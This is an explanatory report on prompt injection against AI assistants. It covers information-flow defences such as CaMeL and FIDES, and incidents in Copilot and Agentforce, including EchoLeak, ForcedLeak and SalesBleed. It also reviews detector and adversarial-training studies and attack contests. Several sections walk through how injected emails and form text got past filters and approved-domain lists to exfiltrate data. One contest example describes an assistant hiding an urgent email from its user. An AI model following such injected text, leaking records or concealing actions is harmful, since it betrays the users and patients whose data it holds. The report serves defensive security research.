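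Garby and colleagues tried to recover such tasks in their own assistant, Randori. Randori's model writes its program before it sees any outside data, and while doing so it may mark certain data as acceptable for a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice the share that CaMeL completed with policy checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the assistant to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

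When Randori wasn't permitted to mark data as acceptable, it blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks. With one model, the share of tasks completed fell from 75 to 62.5 percent. According to Garby and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers place this kind of case outside the threats that CaMeL is meant to stop. That is reasonable, because labeling a file as untrusted doesn't show whether the invoice in it is genuine. To catch a false invoice, the clinic would need other evidence, such as the supplier's usual account number.

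### Leaks that the labels miss

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL doesn't automatically block side channels, such as timing, errors or the number of times a program repeats a harmless request. The paper recommends limiting repetitions, combining repeated requests into one, and blocking actions or asking the user when the number of repetitions depends on confidential data.

FIDES accepts some of these leaks by design. It tracks data that flows directly into a message, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the assistant's tool calls. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking all such leaks would be too restrictive, because after reading anything secret, the assistant could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. Their model also excludes timing and network packet sizes.

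Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Its interpreter sometimes loses a label it should keep, and the tracking does not cover the code that restarts a failed program. CaMeL censors error messages to limit what restarts can reveal, but this gives no formal guarantee. According to Garby and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers call a formal treatment of their design a "crucial direction" for later work.

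Garby and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the interpreter Randori runs on has a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing the secret data can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The guarantee depends on developers labelling the data correctly and putting checks on the right tools.

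*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which instead checks the program before running it. The model writes in the programming language Scala, and the compiler rejects code that could send classified data to a tool that lacks permission to receive it. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials.

### Use in commercial products

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building assistants. According to Microsoft's documentation, data can carry a public or private label, or one tied to a user's identity. The clinic could use the last kind to label each file with its patient's identity. Developers no longer have to build the tracking themselves, though the release doesn't include data on how many have adopted it or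 how well it works with real customers.

Google Cloud has adopted a related idea in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the platform compares each tool call with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language before running it. Such rules are easier to write than labels and formal policies, but software has to interpret them and can misinterpret them, which can't happen when it only compares two lists of readers.

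## June 2025 to December 2026: leaks from workplace assistants and customer databases

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce work with a company's mail, files and customer records. From 2025 onwards, researchers showed several times that someone without an account at the company could make these assistants leak private data just by sending an email or filling in a public web form. Microsoft and Salesforce used filters and lists of approved web addresses to prevent such leaks, but the researchers got around them. The vendors fixed the gaps one at a time.

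### EchoLeak

Copilot answers a question by searching the material its user is allowed to open. That includes emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Copilot also searches emails from strangers. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one such email could make Copilot leak the user's other material. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

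The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked if the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot's search returned the email along with internal files. Copilot couldn't send email, so the data had to leave in a web address. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), describes three controls that failed in turn.

The first defence was a classifier that looked for injected text in incoming content. It missed the attacker's email, which read like normal business correspondence. The second was a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The third was the browser's content security policy, which allowed images only from approved domains. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser therefore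 contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker. The user might have noticed a broken image, but the injected text kept Copilot from naming the email as a source.

In EchoLeak, Copilot read only what the victim was entitled to read, and the data leaked afterwards through a request to an outside server. As at Slack, the attack did not have to bypass permissions, so TechRepublic's description of EchoLeak as a way around Copilot's permission model is inexact. A system like FIDES could have blocked the request, however the email was worded.

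Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May 2025, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the kind of link it had previously missed from outside content. They also mention reports of new options that keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Those options come closest to addressing the cause, but if Copilot ignores outside email, it can't help much with a customer's complaint.

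The case study calls EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. The only known leak was the researchers' own demonstration. Whether EchoLeak was the first depends on the definition, since researchers had already made Slack AI and other live products disclose data.

### The lethal trifecta

On 16 June 2025, five days after Microsoft's advisory, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described three features that such cases shared: the assistant had access to private data, it read content that an attacker could influence, and it could send data out. If an assistant has all three features, an attacker can easily trick it into leaking the private data. None of the three is a programming error, so an assistant can be vulnerable even if all its software works as designed.

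Willison lists 17 reports of this kind of attack on working products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the assistant's means of sending data out. This is the easiest of the three conditions to remove, because an email assistant has to read email, much of it from strangers, and would be of little use without access to its user's data.

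Willison was more worried about people who combine tools themselves, because no single vendor can then stop the data from leaving. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to tools, encourages such combinations. One tool can even supply all three ingredients. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people may be able to see. The data would then leave through GitHub itself, so a list of approved addresses that included GitHub would not stop it.

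Willison is deeply suspicious of the filters that many companies sell as protection against these attacks. A product that catches 95 percent of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. He advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three ingredients together.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building assistants that work with a company's customer database. Many Salesforce customers also use Web-to-Lead, which stores what visitors type into a public form in that database as a "lead", a possible sale. This form does for a sales department what the registration form does for the clinic.

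Noma Security, another security company, reported a leak through this form on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News, the attacker put injected text in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the new lead, Agentforce read the text, looked up sensitive information about leads in the database and sent it out in a request for an image.

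A content security policy should have blocked the request, but it still approved a Salesforce-related domain that the company no longer owned. The domain's registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Companies therefore need to keep checking who controls the domains they approve. EchoLeak had instead used an approved service that forwarded requests to other sites.

Salesforce took back control of the domain. From 8 September 2025 it also enforced a list of Trusted URLs for Agentforce and its Einstein assistants, according to The Register (2025). TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside domain their assistants needed or risk disrupting the service. Salesforce described the list as a defence against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The company thus expected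 some injections to keep succeeding. Agentforce could still read forms submitted by strangers and search the customer database.

### Exits other than web addresses

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the company Zenity had already demonstrated another way to get data out of Salesforce. Its attack on the Einstein assistant began with a support case written by an outsider. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reports that the injected text could change the email addresses on all of a company's support cases. The assistant would only have to edit those records, and the company's ordinary email would then send customers' correspondence through a server that the attacker controlled.

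Zenity also showed that a customer service assistant built with Copilot Studio could leak a company's entire customer database, and it found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio assistants that interacted with the public internet. According to Zenity, the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio faults were patched, but vendors marked the others as "won't fix". But Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the Einstein fault on 11 July, and Google said it had recently deployed layered defences against this type of problem.

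Salesforce added a second defence in the same month, according to two August 2025 notices in its *Security Advisories*. It required a person to confirm actions such as changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce described this as a proactive measure against prompt injection and said it was applying the measure to all of Agentforce's standard actions. The ten actions named in the two notices did not include sending an email.

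In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, described a leak that sent data out by email. The text again entered through a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) says that the assistant treated the text as trusted instructions and emailed data about leads. A control on web addresses does not limit who receives an email. Salesforce answered that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it made human confirmation the default for email actions, according to Claw Times. Capsule said that Salesforce had not published an advisory about the flaw or given it a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list of software vulnerabilities.

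PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI products, likewise says that Salesforce's restrictions on web addresses cover only one channel, and that the assistant's ability to call tools needs other controls, such as human approval.

### A form in Copilot Studio

Capsule's other finding concerned Copilot Studio, which Tenable used to build the travel assistant that leaked data. Text that an attacker entered in a SharePoint form could trigger actions connected to a Copilot Studio assistant and send customer data to the attacker's email address.

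Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. MITRE's CVE record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), followed a week later. It describes a flaw that let an attacker without an account view sensitive information over a network, and lists an official fix as available.

In April, Capsule said that this patch had not fully prevented data from leaving, according to Claw Times, which cites a VentureBeat report. The CVE record was last changed on 1 April, before Capsule's announcement, so it can't confirm or refute the claim. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a risk assessment by Adversa AI, another security vendor, says that the product's defences detected the leak but did not block it. Such an alert may help a company investigate, but only after the customer data has reached someone else's mailbox.

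### SalesBleed

On 1 June 2026 Zenity reported that it had used Web-to-Lead to get data out of Agentforce again. It called this set of faults SalesBleed. One was in the Trusted URLs control that Salesforce had begun to enforce after ForcedLeak. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, explains that the check misread some unusual addresses and let them through. Agentforce could then place customer data in the address of an image, and the employee's browser would request the image automatically.

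Even after the request had gone out, Agentforce could show the employee a notice that security policy had blocked the content. The employee would then have had good reason to think the protection had worked.

Data could also leak through Slack. Slack opens links automatically to build previews, so a suitable link in a message was enough to send the data. Zenity also found that Agentforce could post replies in Slack discussions without asking the employee or clearly showing who had prompted them. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages that appeared to come from the company's own assistant.

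The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to 三村's Japanese account of the research, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (2026), the assistant in Zenity's test environment could read the tables of both customer accounts and leads. Zenity warned that an attacker could have used injected text to request anything the assistant's query tool could reach. In a typical installation, that also includes contacts. Processing a new lead might require a search for duplicates, but it seems unlikely to require the size of another customer's deal. Narrower access would have reduced the data an attacker could steal by any route.

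Salesforce made the repairs in stages. It fully fixed the address check on 18 August, according to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, and Zenity confirmed this the next day. On 20 August Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now showed who had prompted them. It confirmed the last change, which made the assistant ask the employee before posting, on 21 September and published its findings three days later. Poireault writes that the August fix remediated the issues, but it fixed only the faulty address check, not the problem with Slack messages.

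ForcedLeak, the email leak and SalesBleed all relied on a stranger's text in a lead form and an assistant that could search the customer database. After each one, Salesforce restricted where the data could go or required a person's approval for certain actions. These fixes stopped the attacks as published, but they left the assistant's access and the untrusted input in place, so the next researcher only had to find another way to get the data out. Zenity says any assistant with a similar design has the "same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

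Salesforce could reasonably reply that customers buy Agentforce to read new leads and compare them with existing records. Removing either ability would remove much of the product. A quarantined model could still reduce each form to a few fixed fields before Agentforce reads it, though this would make the product somewhat less convenient.

### Copilot after EchoLeak

In June 2026 researchers disclosed a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that exposed company files and authentication codes. This time the data left through Bing, Microsoft's own search engine. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) attributes the discovery to researchers, although its headline mentions attackers.

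On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then at the network security company Cato Networks, published three more leaks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as a return to Microsoft 365 Copilot a year later. Each began with an email that Copilot read while answering an ordinary request, whether or not the victim had opened it. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, an isolated environment, but the block failed.

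Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato's researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and benefits from that conclusion, but the repeated use of email as an entry point supports it.

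### When the attacker is already in the chat

The trifecta fits all of these leaks if "communicating outward" includes more than opening a web page. Data left, or could have left, through images, emails, link previews, program code and an edited contact address. A company that checks only whether its assistant can browse the web will miss most of these routes.

The trifecta fits less well when the attacker is the user. Customers of Tenable's travel assistant could read other people's card details in the chat window. The assistant needed no email tool, outside link or image to leak the data, because its reply went straight to the attacker. The trifecta still holds if a reply to an untrusted person counts as outward communication. But then any public assistant that answers questions and can reach other people's records has all three ingredients, and its owner can't remove the outward communication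 without switching the assistant off.

Willison wrote the warning mainly for people who want to protect their own data, and for them the reply is harmless because only they read it. The clinic, however, has to protect patients from each other, and approved addresses would not stop a patient from getting the assistant to show Anna's file.

The trifecta also leaves out attacks that do damage without leaking data. SalesBleed's phishing messages could do harm even if the assistant had no private data to put in them, and injected text could make an assistant cancel orders without sending any data out. Meta's later Rule of Two covers such cases because it counts changing data as well as communicating externally.

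### Severity ratings and evidence of theft

Vendors and agencies rate vulnerabilities with CVSS, a scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. The ratings for these leaks are high, and the evidence that anyone used them to steal data is thin:

| Leak | Severity | Evidence of real theft |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US vulnerability database | None known to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak | 9.4 | Salesforce declined to say |
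| Copilot Studio form | 7.5 from Microsoft | None recorded by the US agency CISA |
| Agentforce email leak | No CVE number, according to Capsule | Only a researchers' demonstration reported |
| SalesBleed | No CVE number | None found in public material |

The two scores for EchoLeak come from GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's catalogue record. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database agree that the attack was easy, needed no account and could seriously harm confidentiality. Microsoft, unlike the database, also judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter data to some degree, which made its score "critical" rather than "high".

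Microsoft answered no to the same two questions for the Copilot Studio leak and scored it 7.5. In both cases an outsider's text made an assistant send private data to the attacker, so the gap between 9.3 and 7.5 is weak evidence of which leak would hurt a customer more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* and The Hacker News both give ForcedLeak a score of 9.4. CVSS scores don't include an attack success rate, so a company can't use that figure to estimate how often Agentforce would have followed the injected text.

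CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak or the Copilot Studio flaw, but it made both entries within three days of the CVE records being published, so they are early assessments. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, calls the April 2026 findings "incidents" and refers to attackers exfiltrating corporate data. Its summary was generated by an AI system and cites only Capsule's discovery, so CISA's record is the better guide to the Copilot Studio flaw.

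Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that criminals rarely used prompt injection and that most of the activity was academic research. The public record of these leaks is consistent with that, but some thefts may have gone unnoticed, because EchoLeak kept its source out of the answer and SalesBleed could show a notice that the content had been blocked.

Salesforce customers can check for past attempts by searching their existing leads for unusual instructions, according to advice repeated by The Hacker News. Text submitted through Web-to-Lead stays in the database, so a search could reveal an attempt months later unless somebody has deleted the record. Until then, the text can take effect again each time an employee asks the assistant about that lead.

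## October 2025 to November 2026: trained resistance and filters against adaptive attackers

The EchoLeak email got past a Microsoft filter meant to catch emails like it. Developers still rely on such filters, and on training models to resist injected text, because neither method requires removing an assistant's tools or its access to data. Both work well against attacks that researchers wrote in advance, but much less well against attackers who keep revising their text.

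### Training on simulated attacks

In adversarial training, developers expose a model to attacks and adjust it until it carries on with the user's task. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this and was published along with the trained models.

Training begins with an ordinary collection of instructions and data. In one example, the instruction asks for a recipe and the data is the word "omelette". A program adds an unrelated question about yoga to the data. The original model then writes two answers, one to the recipe request without the extra question and one to the yoga question alone. Training makes the model more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second when it sees the recipe request and the yoga question together.

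If x is the combined text, y₁ the desirable answer and y₂ the undesirable one, the training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and the constant β scales the comparison. The total falls as y₁ gains probability relative to y₂. Comparing both answers' probabilities with those from the original model discourages changes unrelated to security.

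An earlier recipe, SecAlign, always put the injected question at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was sometimes the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injected questions to the beginning of the data. With Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5 to 84.5 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for the original model.

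The source of the example answers also mattered. Attacks on the trained model succeeded 28.5 percent of the time on the InjecAgent benchmark when GPT-5 wrote the answers, and 0.5 percent when the model learned from its own. Chen and colleagues think that answers in another model's style divert the training from security.

With both changes, the attack success rate fell from 53.8 to 0.5 percent on InjecAgent and from 14.7 to 1.9 percent on AgentDojo. The method assumes that the software labels outside text correctly and the user is honest, so it is not meant to stop a patient who asks for Anna's file.

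### Detectors and output filters

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. It reads an email or tool result before the assistant does and gives it a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the task. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless text. An output filter applies a similar test to what the assistant writes and replaces anything it rejects with a refusal.

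Some detectors check how a model behaves instead of how the untrusted text is worded. DataSentinel gives a model a small secret task together with the untrusted text, and treats failure at the task as a sign of injection. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

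An output filter whose only input is the answer can't distinguish a reply to Anna from the same reply to a stranger, so it has to block both or allow both.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, measured what detectors cost in finished work. They ran five fixed attacks from AgentDojo and elsewhere against an assistant built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
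|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

PromptGuard's results varied more than its average suggests. It stopped almost every attempt with three of the attacks but let through 20.0 and 31.2 percent with the other two. When PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel flag a tool result, they also discard all of it, including harmless data the user needed, so the assistant finishes fewer tasks. An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop the assistant from working. For a clinic, that is usually better than a leak, but staff who lose too many summaries may turn the detector off.

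CaMeL, which plans its tool calls before reading untrusted text, let 1.7 percent of the same attacks through. When not under attack, it completed 57.7 percent of tasks, a rate much closer to the undefended assistant's than in the three earlier studies.

### Personal data at a simulated bank

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether an assistant would leak personal data it had seen during a task. The tests used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and a fixed injection that impersonated the customer and asked the assistant to send personal data to an outside email address. Four versions of the injection asked for different data, some including the customer's password.

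Most of the six models leaked some data in about 20 percent of cases, and Llama 4 did so in about 40 percent. Requests for the password alone failed against every model except Llama 4, but requests for other personal data succeeded 93 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had apparently learned to keep passwords secret, but not to check who would receive an account balance. Much of the data a clinic holds, such as addresses and appointment times, is more like an account balance than a password.

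Alizadeh and colleagues then added four defences to an assistant built on GPT-4o. They tested it on the original 16 tasks and on a larger set of 48, which included those 16. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack:

| Defence | Leaks, 16 tasks | Completed, 16 tasks | Leaks, 48 tasks | Completed, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 87.5% | 11.4% | 81.2% |
| Markers around tool results | 7.0% | 78.8% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
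| Repeating the user's request | 0% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| Input detector | 0% | 43.8% | 1.5% | 47.9% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 3.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 83.3% |

Repeating the user's request produced no leaks on the small set, but the assistant completed only a quarter of its tasks there, so it had few chances to leak. On the larger set, the assistant worked normally and leaked 7.3 percent of the time. The small set's 64 combinations of task and injection were also too few to rule out leaks, since zero leaks in 64 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.6 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence bound).

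Restricting the tools gave the best balance on the larger set, probably because few banking tasks involve sending email and an assistant without an email tool can't email anyone's data. The defence would help less in an office where every task needs email.

The leak rates may be somewhat too high. The scoring code for an expanded version of the test counted data as leaked if it appeared in the assistant's answer, even though that answer goes to the customer who owns the data. A more serious limitation is that nobody revised the injections after a defence stopped them, which could make the rates too low.

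### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences against attackers who revise their text. For each defence, the researchers chose an attack they thought likely to beat it.

The researchers' automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes text, scores the target's response, and uses the more promising candidates to produce the next ones. Some versions train the attacking model as they go (reinforcement learning), some search through variations, and some use the target model's internal calculations (gradient-based attacks). The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

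| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Adversarial training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Adversarial training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Adversarial training | 100% |
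| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a neutral request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta-SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent. A company that relied on those figures would have thought its assistant almost immune to prompt injection.

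The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers evaluated each defence by its own method. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. An attack on StruQ counted as successful if it made the model produce a chosen phrase; it didn't have to steal data. None of the 12 defences was a system design like CaMeL.

On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore still fail against human attackers. The researchers conclude that a good evaluation should try as hard as possible to break a defence and "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They advise developers of new defences to attack their own work by hand and to make it easy for others to do so.

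They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They are more critical of adversarial training that uses a fixed set of attacks. In image recognition, where researchers have studied the problem for longer, adversarial training helped only when a program kept generating new attacks against the model during training.

These attackers had two advantages that a criminal might lack: a large computing budget and a search program that received each detector's confidence score after every try. A stranger who fills in the clinic's registration form sees no score. The near-total success rates show that a determined expert can beat these defences, but not that ordinary criminals usually would. Testing against such strong attackers is still reasonable for a product that claims to protect secrets, because an attacker may be able to practise on a copy of a public detector before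 approaching the clinic.

Attacks described as "adaptive" also vary widely in effort. He and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on a smaller Llama model, using small open models to write and score the attacks. The stronger of two automated searches succeeded on 12.5 percent of tasks. The 96 percent in *The Attacker Moves Second* came from different attackers and different defended models, so the two results don't contradict each other.

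### Thousands of copies of one attack

If training on fixed attacks works poorly, a developer might have a program generate thousands of new ones. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training on generated attacks can also work poorly.

Researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful of these attacks worked on 47.5 percent of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 27.5 percent against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

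He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases:

| Model and training method | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct answers | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
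| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct answers | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Only the first gap is large, at 19 tasks against 11. The others are one or two tasks out of 40. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked these 40 because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results therefore support only the conclusion that more attacks don't guarantee better training. Because they compare two trained models, they don't show that training left a model easier to hijack than no training would have.

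The explanation He and colleagues offer is that the attack programs repeat themselves. A program that finds a working trick earns the same reward for reusing it on the next task. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a reworded trick can pass as new.

To test this, the researchers used language models to describe the trick behind each successful attack and grouped the descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 even as the collection kept growing.

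Their own attack program, part of a system called PIPETTE, earns an extra reward of

success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 or 0 and E is the score for how fully the known strategies explain the new attack. A reworded copy of an old trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The score on unseen attacks rose to about 0.60. Training on PIPETTE's collection reduced the worst result in all four cases, to between 2.5 and 20 percent.

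The full system also trains the assistant to check that each planned tool call serves the user's request. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. The researchers tested three other models against attackers that could revise each attack about 250 times. The share of tasks on which the stronger attack succeeded fell from 92.5 to 10 percent for gpt-oss-20b, from 70 to 5 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and from 17.5 to 2.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

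These are large improvements, but the small attacking models were not told how PIPETTE works. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also looked strong until attackers put in more effort.

### A contest for hidden attacks

In March 2026 Gray Swan published results from a second public contest, this one limited to indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The assistants used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

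Participants had to make the assistant do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker's marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline. A log of the assistant's tool calls may exist, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

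Code checked whether the assistant had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each to pass. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the code and two only the language model.

Excluding four early scenarios, attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. The contest also included Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was produced by the adversarial training described above. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open models, which were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models.

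The concealment rule makes the contest's success rates understate the risk to private records. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on its answer. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in 1 to 3 percent. If the clinic's assistant emailed Anna's file to a stranger and then told the receptionist, a scenario that required concealment would not count the attack as a success, even though the file had leaked. If the assistant told the receptionist promptly, the clinic could at least warn Anna.

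Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. An outsider who emails a company usually knows neither. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the contest doesn't measure attacks that develop over a longer exchange.

"Upper bound" is still too strong a term because it reflects how much the attackers knew but not how skilled they were. The average includes attempts by beginners, and an expert with the same information could do better. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so customers may see different rates.

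### A hundred attempts at half a percent

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 independently had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. It would pass 50 percent at the 139th attempt and 95 percent at the 598th. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 percent, it would reach 59 percent in ten attempts.

In practice, attempts are not independent, partly because attackers reuse what works. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found text that works against one of these models therefore has a far better than 0.5 percent chance on the next attempt. Successful attacks can also work on other models. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other contest models. One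 family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Differences between scenarios have the opposite effect. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one should have succeeded in about 80 percent of the scenarios, but this happened in only 35 percent. Uneven effort may explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that the model was weak in some scenarios and much stronger in others.

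The earlier Gray Swan benchmark results for Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. A strong attack succeeded in 4.7 percent of single attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 100 attempts would be above 99 percent, but the measured rate was 63 percent. Assuming independence can therefore exaggerate the risk in an average scenario and understate it in a weak one, which an attacker can look for.

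### Rates with different units

Anthropic reports prompt injection tests in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One card's tests include attacks by outside specialists, automated adaptive attacks and a live bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest (best) result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But it described the model's overall results in tests of malicious attacks on agents as broadly comparable to those of its predecessors Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

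These results are easy to misread because the same model can have several attack success rates. For Opus 4.5, the rate was 0.5 percent across all contest attempts, 2.5 percent for attacks that had already beaten at least one model, and 4.7 percent for a single strong attack on the earlier benchmark. PIPETTE's 10 percent for gpt-oss-20b is the share of tasks on which at least one of about 250 revisions succeeded, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.5 percent, which is a rate per attempt.

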